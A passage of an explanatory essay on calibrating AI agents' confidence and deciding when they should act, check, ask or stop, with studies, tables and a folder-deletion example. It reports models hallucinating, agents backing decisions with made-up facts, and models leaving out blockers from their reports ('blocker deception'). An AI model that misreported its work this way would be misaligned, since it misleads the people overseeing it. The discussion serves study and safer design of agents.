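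Recalibration also assumes that the tasks stay the same. Suppose the company moves its agent to harder work, where it succeeds only 40% of the time at a stated 0.9. The old correction still turns that 0.9 into 0.75. The order of the scores may survive the move better than the success rates do, in which case refitting *b* alone would repair much of the damage with few new outcomes. (Noticing such a change in an agent already in use is a separate problem.)

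### Why "I don't know" scores badly

Some overconfidence may come from the way developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate text that includes some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theorem implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

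Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for it and one gave partial credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software projects. An agent that stops because the user's request is unclear scores no better on it than one that submits a broken change.

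Their remedy is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for an error. The model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is also the threshold for deleting a folder when the benefit of deletion is 1. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40.

| Penalty *L* | Probability above which to answer | Score if it always guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
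|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −200 | 60 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The formula gives 3.)

The follow-up paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. When the question stated no scoring rule, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

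The researchers also tried stating the rule in the question. When the rule deducted 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling the models the penalty was therefore not enough to make them cautious. These models are now about a year old, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a good safeguard, but not that changing the scores would change the models that companies release. Other pressures also discourage such safeguards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so training on their preferences rewards making up a plausible answer over admitting ignorance. New benchmark rules wouldn't remove that incentive.

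Another objection is that no scoring rule can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a model can always abstain. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions, because the proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know".

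Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is unlike ordinary use. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad. That is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, since the damage from a wrong deletion depends on the folder.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When it came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

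wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
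| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 2026 |

The figure for Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the other three from its post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

Astra's rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it got wrong or declined, not among all the answers it gave. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%, but only 10% of its answers are wrong. A second model that answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of 10%, but 29% of the answers it gives are wrong.

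Real models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall results on the test, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, about 12% of Fable's answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of 8%.

Such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing is partly the developers' choice and that they can resist the incentive to guess. The rate is only indirect evidence of how agents behave, because a model that guesses an obscure date may still check whether anything uses a folder.

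### A reward that favours honest probabilities

Much of the training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence *q* with its answer, and they subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. They call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

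reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − *q*)²

reward for a wrong answer = −*q*²

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the second term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. With a 70% chance of being right, the model scores 0.49 on average by stating 0.7, 0.45 by stating 0.5 and 0.40 by stating 1. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The first term, *p*², rises with *p*, so the model also gets its highest average score by giving the answer most likely to be right.

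The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it can favor deliberately wrong answers because its penalty has no upper limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports that confidence would receive 0.5 + log 0.5, or −0.19, on average. If it gave a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it would receive 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same warning. The Brier penalty can cause the same problem if it is weighted too heavily. At three times the weight, honest reporting would average 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is again less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

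Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HotpotQA. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so that low confidence would often be justified.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
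| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is no better than chance. On the other question sets, its calibration was worse than before training, which is more direct evidence for the incentive argument than counting benchmarks. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point. Its Brier score of 0.21 was modestly better than the 0.235 it would get by always stating its success rate as its confidence.

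Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high, though, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

### Training an agent on how its tasks end

Researchers have since extended this kind of reward to tool use and long written answers. Hathidara notes, however, that these methods score confidence against the current answer or step. A correct step can still be part of a task that fails. In an October 2026 study, Hathidara instead scored the confidence at every step against the task's final outcome.

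The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, the simulated household. At each step it wrote an action and its confidence that the task would eventually succeed. It tried each task six times, and every step took the outcome *Y* of its attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The calibration part of the reward was

1 − (confidence − *Y*)²

which is highest on average when the confidence equals the chance of success from that point. The agent also earned a reward for completing tasks. A control group had the same training without the calibration part.

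| ALFWorld | Before training | Control | Four versions with the calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56% to 66% |

Much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably because failed attempts run to the step limit. Always answering 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054.

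Every version of the reward also had a term to keep the confidences from collapsing to 0 or 1. Adding a term to a proper scoring rule can make it improper. In two versions the term favoured confidences near 50%, and with the weights in the plainer of these, an agent with a 5.7% chance of success would earn the most by stating about 18%. This probably explains why these two versions had an ECE of about 0.115, while the other two, which rewarded differences between steps instead, had about 0.05.

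The last row of the table is better evidence that the confidence became more useful. *Selective execution* means letting the agent continue only where it is most confident and handing over the rest. Among the most confident 10% of the first three steps, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The gain was clear in three of the four versions, and with a cut-off at 25% it was clear in all four. But at least a third of the most confident steps still belonged to failed attempts, which is far too many for an irreversible action. Choosing the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence worked no better after training than before.

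The gain in ALFWorld came mainly from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. In a second environment, a text adventure, the agent also got better at distinguishing good attempts at the same task from bad ones, but only in the first few steps. Each version had just one training run, so small differences between versions may be noise.

### Confidence that follows consistency

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudever studied what a model learns when it learns to predict its own accuracy. Ten small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. The researchers then trained each model, together with a probe on its activations, to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

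Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's answers / log of the number of options)

Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

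On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from unfamiliar topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on medical questions that it reliably got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing. Across all the models and question sets, confidence shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

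Yax and colleagues suggest that on questions close to its training data, a model learns which topics it is good at, much as an outside observer could. On other questions, it can judge only from its own answers, and it can't distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. The largest models in the study are small by current standards, and none could reason or look anything up, so an agent with tools might catch some of these errors, which repeated sampling would miss.

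Recalibration doesn't solve this either. Suppose an agent checks 100 folders and is 99% confident each time that nothing uses the folder. It is right about 90. Programs read the other 10 but never write to them, so the agent, which relies on the log of writes, gets all 10 wrong. Recalibration lowers its confidence to 90% for all 100 folders. The agent is now perfectly calibrated on this record, but if a backup existed and the threshold for deletion were 0.67, it would still delete the 10 folders in use.

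Recalibrating the read-only folders separately would fix the agent's confidence estimates, but someone first has to discover that these folders are different. The estimates don't show the difference, so that person has to find it from outcomes or from evidence the agent hasn't used, such as a log of reads.

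## Deciding whether to act, check, ask or stop

A company can recalibrate its agent so that it is right half the time when it reports 50% confidence, but the agent still can't decide what to do next from its confidence alone. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that it should delete backup_old. At least four kinds of doubt could lead to that estimate, and each has a different remedy.

| Source of the doubt | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
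|---|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | The engineer may prefer to compress old folders | Ask the engineer | Searching the server again |
| A fact is missing | The agent hasn't checked whether the reporting program still runs | Read the job schedule | Asking an engineer who doesn't know either |
| A tool is unreliable | The search for the folder's name timed out and returned nothing | Repeat the search, or check another way | Thinking longer about the empty result |
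| Nothing cheap would settle it | Nobody at the company knows how long it must keep the invoices | Leave the folder alone and hand over the decision | More searching |

Repeating a search helps only if the tool fails at random. If the agent lacks permission to open a directory, the search will miss that directory every time, and the agent needs another way to check, such as a log of reads. An agent should usually look things up before asking questions, because look-ups take seconds and don't interrupt anyone. It should ask first if the answer could make the look-ups pointless.

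Lin and colleagues argue that a single score is too coarse for agents, partly because some of the uncertainty lies in tools and surroundings, which a model can't estimate by introspection. They also separate the chance that a run will fail from how much intervening would help, which they call *intervention advantage*. Suppose one run has a 30% chance of success that nothing can improve, and another has an 80% chance, which asking one question would raise to 99%. Intervening wherever confidence is lowest would mean choosing the first run and gaining nothing.

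### Two numbers instead of one

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a prompt that separates doubt about the request from doubt about the action. At each step, the agent first rates its *request uncertainty*. A 0 means the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

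Matsnev ran five models in an online shop and a simulated household, with 100 tasks for each method in each environment. Half of the tasks lacked a detail, such as a product's colour or the place to put a mug. An agent that asked about one of these tasks received the full request. The two comparison methods had only one confidence number, but their prompts also told the agent to ask if the goal was ambiguous.

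The main measure was *F1*, which combines the share of the agent's questions that it needed to ask with the share of ambiguous tasks on which it asked. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | F1, shop | F1, household | Tasks completed, shop | Tasks completed, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number, then forgotten | 0.18 | 0.39 | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| One number, kept in the transcript | 0.21 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 41.1% |
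| Two numbers | 0.46 | 0.68 | 10.3% | 37.3% |

The two-number method is clearly better than the others at choosing when to ask, but an agent that asked on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, so a fairer measure is the share of tasks on which the agent chose correctly whether to ask. By this measure, the two-number method scored 68% in the household and 49% in the shop, where a coin toss would get 50%. GLM-4.7 did best in the shop, with 72%.

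Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks, even though the agent received the full request when it asked a justified question. DeepSeek's success rate in the household fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was ambiguous and little on the action, and calls this *capability dilution*. The evidence for it is mixed. Across all the tests, including ordinary tasks with nothing removed, average success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be chance. GPT-5.1's fall from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites is harder to dismiss. Checking the request in a separate call before the task starts might avoid the problem, but Matsnev didn't test this.

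The confidence scores can rank runs without being usable as probabilities. With the simplest method in the ordinary shop, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 but an ECE of 0.48. The model succeeded on 32% of tasks, while its confidence averaged about 80%. On the simulated websites, the scores ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42.

The request scores aren't probabilities either, since a score of 0.5 stands for a description that models apply differently. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 in the household setting from 0.72 to 0.88, but GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07 because it almost stopped asking. Anyone using this method has to choose the cut-off from their own model's results.

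### Agents that decide before they investigate

An agent can't respond to doubt it doesn't have. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a set of 750 tasks in which the first page often points to the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history. The tasks involve reviewing Wikipedia edits, handling disputes for an online shop and moderating Reddit posts. The researchers ran eight models on a sample of 115 tasks, with at most 25 steps per task, then repeated the tasks with hints about which evidence to check.

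| Average over eight models | Wikipedia | Shop | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required pages visited | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Score for reasoning | 37% | 31% | 26% |
| Score for the decision | 54% | 41% | 65% |
| Change in pages visited with hints (points) | +3 | +16 | +9 |
| Change in decision score with hints (points) | 0 | +11 | +8 |

The Wikipedia figure of 30% means the agents hardly investigated at all, since each task required three or four pages and one of these could be the page that opened automatically. Decisions scored higher than reasoning in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and subject, which suggests that agents often reached the right decision without the evidence for it. A company that checked only the decisions would not notice the missing evidence.

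Hints helped agents find evidence in all three subjects, so the agents could reach it but often didn't without prompting. The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the better of two kinds of hint for each model and subject. Even with this selection, hints didn't improve Wikipedia decisions on average, and five of the eight models did worse. Sakib and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that these tasks require the agent to overturn a convincing first impression, and that hints help it see the contradiction but not resolve it. The pattern they describe resembles the results on the car-wash questions, where models often noticed the problem but went ahead anyway.

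In 12.6% of 2,424 runs, agents also supported their decisions with fabricated facts, such as numbers that weren't on any page they had opened. Without hints, the average was between 18% and 23%, depending on the subject.

Asking someone doesn't reliably help if the agent can't judge the answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers appealed the agents' decisions. GPT-5.1 reversed 60% of its correct decisions after a misleading appeal, and fully corrected none of its wrong ones after a truthful appeal with evidence. Some agents admitted the mistake but never lifted the ban or issued the refund.

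### Reflecting only when confidence is low

Rethinking every step is slow, and it gives the agent more chances to talk itself out of a good decision. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a method with two processes. The fast one keeps the agent's confidence at each step in its transcript, with an explanation of its doubts, so that later steps can take them into account. If confidence falls below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the slow process begins:

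1. The agent discards its proposed action and tries the step again three times, with an instruction to address the doubts it just described.
2. For each different action, the software adds up the confidences of the attempts that chose it and divides by three.
3. If the best score is still below the threshold and the agent was working from a shortened transcript, it loads the full one and reflects again.

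Suppose the agent chooses to ask the head of accounts in two attempts, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and to delete backup_old in a third, with a confidence of 0.95. Asking scores 0.5 and deleting scores 0.32, so the one very confident attempt doesn't outweigh the two that agree. Because the attempts disagree, even the best score is below any threshold in the usual range, and the agent would go back to the full transcript, which may contain the configuration file.

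| Tasks completed | Household | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Choosing among repeated samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Fast process only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Slow process only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Reflecting selectively beat reflecting at every step, and most of the gain came from the slow process. Selective reflection beat repeated sampling by a smaller margin. Judging by the percentages, each environment probably had about 140 tasks, so that margin is only seven or eight tasks and could be due to chance.

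According to the paper, the method corrected 14.3% of failures and spoiled 3.6% of successes. These figures are consistent with the 10.7-point gain in the household setting only if both are shares of all tasks. In that case, the method corrected about 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes, which is a better result than the paper's wording suggests.

Reflection also made the agent more confident, often more in failed runs than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". An agent that starts at 0.7, reflects, and arrives at 0.99 may have found no new evidence, so it shouldn't delete anything on the strength of that increase. Reflection is useful for backup_old if it leads the agent to open a file it hasn't opened yet. It doesn't help an agent that is wrongly confident from the start, because that agent never triggers reflection.

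### Blocking an action until someone confirms its premises

Another approach is to require certain checks before an action, however confident the agent is. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant keep a written list of the claims that justify a decision, each marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. Software outside the model blocks a consequential action until every claim the action depends on is committed, unless a human expert overrides the block and the system records the risk.

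In one example, a teacher plans to move a pupil on to harder physics after the pupil scores 85% on practice questions. The plan depends on the claim that a high score means the pupil understands the material. When the pupil can't explain the idea or apply it to swimming, that claim becomes contested. The assistant then proposes a short test of understanding instead of more practice.

An agent can use a claim's status to tell whether it is settled, and its type to decide what to do if it isn't. The agent should reconsider the goal if the dispute is about goals, investigate if it is about facts, and seek agreement on a standard if it is about standards of evidence. It should raise a dispute only if resolving it could change the decision, which is the value-of-information rule applied to premises.

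For backup_old, the list might contain three claims: no program reads from or writes to the folder, no law requires the company to keep its contents, and the engineer is happy for the agent to delete files. The log doesn't record reads, so it could never confirm the first claim, and the agent would have to stop even at a confidence of 0.999.

The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and somebody has to think of the legal claim before the software can block anything because of it. An agent that counts the same note three times could also present the first claim as well supported. The Wikipedia results are another concern because agents that found more of the evidence didn't make better decisions. A required check is therefore most useful when a program can verify the result, for example by confirming that no configuration file names the folder.

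### Robots that ask when several options remain

*Conformal prediction* takes a different route. It uses past cases to turn a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person:

1. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
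2. The researchers collect *N* past cases in which they know the right option. For each case, they record 1 minus the probability that the model gave that option.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate *ε*, sort the recorded numbers from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

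Suppose there are 19 past cases and the acceptable failure rate is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th number is 0.8, the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.70 for deleting the folder, 0.25 for compressing it and 0.05 for leaving it alone, two options remain, so the agent asks. If they are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, only deleting remains, so the agent deletes the folder.

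The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work, but poor calibration can make the model ask for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards the last options on the list. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

The guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be independent draws from the same kind of situation. Steps within a task are not independent, because what the robot sees at step 2 depends on what it did at step 1. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole task as one case. They score each past task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.4. The cut-off calculated from these scores applies at every step,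 and the guarantee covers the whole task, so there is no need to multiply the confidences of individual steps.

The tasks themselves must still be independent and similar to the past ones. A company that moves its agent from temporary files to accounting records loses the guarantee. The method also assumes that the person gives the right answer when asked.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, close to the target of 75%. Without help, it completed 38%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, produced equally good plans but required help at 72% of steps.

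The method has two limits that matter for irreversible actions. The failure rate is an average, so all the failures could fall on the folders that the accounts department needs. Very low failure rates also require many past cases. A rate of 0.2% requires at least 499, and with fewer, the method keeps every option, so the agent always asks.

### When people approve out of habit

A robot that asks for help in 92% of its tasks saves people little attention. Frequent questions can also make the answers worse, because someone who has approved forty harmless deletions may not read the forty-first request carefully.

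In the earlier example of 100 folders, five of them still in use, asking about every folder gained 75, but only because the person always answered correctly. If they wrongly approve one of the five, the loss of 99 brings the result down to −24, which is worse than leaving all the folders alone. On average, asking is worthwhile only if the person catches at least about 85% of the dangerous requests.

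Raising the number of approvals an agent needs can therefore make it less safe if people stop reading them. It is better for the agent to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, and to handle the rest itself after making a backup. The wording also matters, because "May I delete backup_old?" invites a yes. The question would be more useful if the agent explained that the accounts department's reporting program looks for last year's invoices in backup_old, that there is no second copy, and that it doesn't know whether the program still runs. Jain and colleagues similarly recommend showing the person only the claim in doubt, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two options.

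If a request also shows the agent's confidence, a label such as "97% sure" could discourage the person from checking. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may treat high confidence as a guarantee.

### Saying what remains unknown

AI companies also give their models written guidance on uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should express uncertainty, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Users and developers can change these defaults. The *Model Spec* also ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one, whereas most benchmarks score no answer and a wrong answer equally.

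OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others include honesty and transparency. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also calls for calibrated confidence. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so the constitution tells Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. It says the moment before a destructive action is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. That fits the calculation for backup_old, but neither the 2025 Model Spec nor the constitution specifies how sure a model must be, so whoever deploys the agent still has to set that threshold.

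Written guidance also doesn't ensure that a model reports the problems it runs into. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception", although leaving out an obstacle misleads the user whether or not the model has anything like an intent to deceive.

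Such an omission could make the engineer's caution ineffective. If the agent reports that it searched the server and found nothing that uses backup_old, the engineer will probably approve the deletion. If it adds that it couldn't open the accounts department's directory, the engineer knows where to look. The software that runs the agent can attach a list of every failed, refused or timed-out command to each request for approval, without relying on the model to report them.

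## Measuring calibration in an agent that is in use

A company might let its agent delete folders without asking whenever the agent's confidence is above 0.998. Test results from the spring don't show that the agent is still right that often in the autumn, on different servers and with different folders. The company has to measure the agent on its actual work:

1. Define success and harm separately, before looking at any results. An agent that frees up the disk by deleting last year's invoices has completed the task and also done serious harm. Give each kind of action a severity, based on whether anyone can undo it and at what cost.
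2. Record the agent's confidence in a specific claim, such as "nothing uses backup_old", before each consequential action. Do the same when the agent decides not to act.
3. Draw a random sample of these records. Have someone check the claims without seeing the agent's confidence or its explanation.
4. Work out calibration and discrimination for each type of task and each level of severity.
5. Repeat all of this after every change to the model, the tools or the instructions.

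The calculations are easy. It is much harder to find out whether the agent was right.

### Outcomes that come late or never

If the agent deletes backup_old in March, the accounts department may not look for the invoices stored there until it closes the year in December. A report in April would count the deletion as a success. The company should therefore set a waiting period for each kind of harm, such as thirteen months for accounting records, and treat each case as unresolved until that period ends.

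Suppose that out of 1,000 deletions, 880 have turned out right, 20 have turned out wrong and 100 are unresolved. The success rate is between 88% and 98%. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives 97.8%, but that assumes they will turn out like the others, and deletions of folders that people use once a year may well be wrong more often. Older records can narrow the range. If 40% of past errors came to light within a month, six errors in the first month suggest about 15 in total.

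When the agent leaves a folder alone, or the engineer refuses permission to delete it, nobody learns whether deletion would have been safe. A company that scores only the deletions can't tell whether its agent is too cautious. This is one reason to record the agent's confidence in a claim such as "nothing uses this folder", which a person can check even if the folder is never deleted. The company could also make the folder unavailable for a few weeks and see what breaks, though this might miss a program that runs once a year.

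A person who steps in partway through a task also makes it harder to tell how the agent would have done alone. The task may end well even though the agent was about to do something harmful, so the audit should score the claim the agent made before the person stepped in.

### Random audits and weights

Nobody can check everything, and people tend to check whatever looks suspicious. If the engineer looks only at deletions with a confidence below 0.9, overconfidence at 0.999 will never show up. If the engineer looks only at complaints, the audit will consist mostly of errors. A random draw avoids both problems, and it can still favour the dangerous actions as long as the company knows each action's chance of selection. Each checked case then gets a weight:

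weight = 1 / chance of selection

For example, an agent makes 10,000 deletions in a year, 500 of them irreversible. The company checks half of the irreversible ones and one in 50 of the rest.

| | Deletions | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Weight | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 500 | 250 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Reversible | 9,500 | 190 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 440 | 22 | – | 140 |

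The unweighted error rate is 22 out of 440, or 5%. The weighted estimate is 140 out of 10,000, or 1.4%. The same weights can be used to measure calibration. In each group of cases with similar confidence, the success rate is the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of the checked cases.

Large weights make an estimate imprecise. Two errors in the sample of reversible deletions are compatible with about 12 to 360 errors among all 9,500 deletions. Weights also can't account for actions that had no chance of being sampled, so even the most routine category needs a few checks. And they can't correct for a checker who skips the difficult cases.

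### A good average with a dangerous group inside it

Now suppose this agent gave a confidence of 0.99 for every reversible deletion and 0.999 for every irreversible one. By the audit's estimates, it was right about 98.9% and 92% of the time. The ECE is

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.079 = 0.004

which looks excellent. Yet the agent was wrong about one irreversible deletion in twelve while claiming to be wrong about one in a thousand. At the stakes we assumed for backup_old, each irreversible deletion lost 7 on average, or 3,500 for all 500.

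The irreversible deletions are only 5% of the total, so their calibration gap has little effect on ECE. The company should report the gap for severe actions separately, along with the number of cases. Lin and colleagues found that pooling can also hide overconfidence that appears only late in a task.

### Labels from another model

Checking by hand is slow, so many companies will use a second model to judge whether the agent was right. A judge can estimate the overall success rate accurately and still be unreliable on individual cases. If an agent makes 1,000 deletions and 950 are right, a judge that accepts 98% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones will accept 931 + 20 = 951. Its estimate of the success rate is 95.1%, close to the true 95%. But it has missed 20 of the 50 errors, and 19 of the 49 deletions it rejected were right.

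A judge can also err mostly in one direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude models as agents, had Claude label whether a person was involved in each action. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. A judge looking for an agent's errors is most likely to be too lenient, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and the judge may find the agent's wrong answer convincing.

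A person should check everything the judge rejects and a random sample of what it accepts. The sample shows how many errors the judge misses, which matters a great deal when errors are rare.

### How many clean cases a threshold needs

If an agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

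(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *e* the logarithm of 1 − *e* is about −*e*. So

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

A threshold of 0.998 allows an error rate of 0.002. To support that threshold, the company needs about 1,500 cases (3/0.002) with no errors, all at a stated confidence above 0.998. If there is one error, it needs about 2,370 cases, and if there are two, it needs about 3,150.

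A good agent may still fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.001, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 cases without an error. Even at 0.0002, the chance is 74%.

The 1,500 cases also have to be independent. If they come from 100 servers with 15 deletions each, and errors on the same server have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as roughly 1,500 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 625 independent cases. If a model checks the cases and catches only 60% of errors, the company needs 2,500 cases instead of 1,500. If the model also rejects 2% of right answers, people will have to look into about 50 false alarms.

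An agent that makes ten such deletions a week would take nearly three years to reach 1,500, by which time the company will have replaced the model. It is usually better to change the action. If the company makes a backup first, so that a mistake costs only 2, the agent can delete without asking when its probability of being right is above 0.9. Supporting that threshold takes 29 clean cases. (At such small numbers the 3/*n* rule is slightly off, and the exact formula is safer.)

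### What benchmarks show

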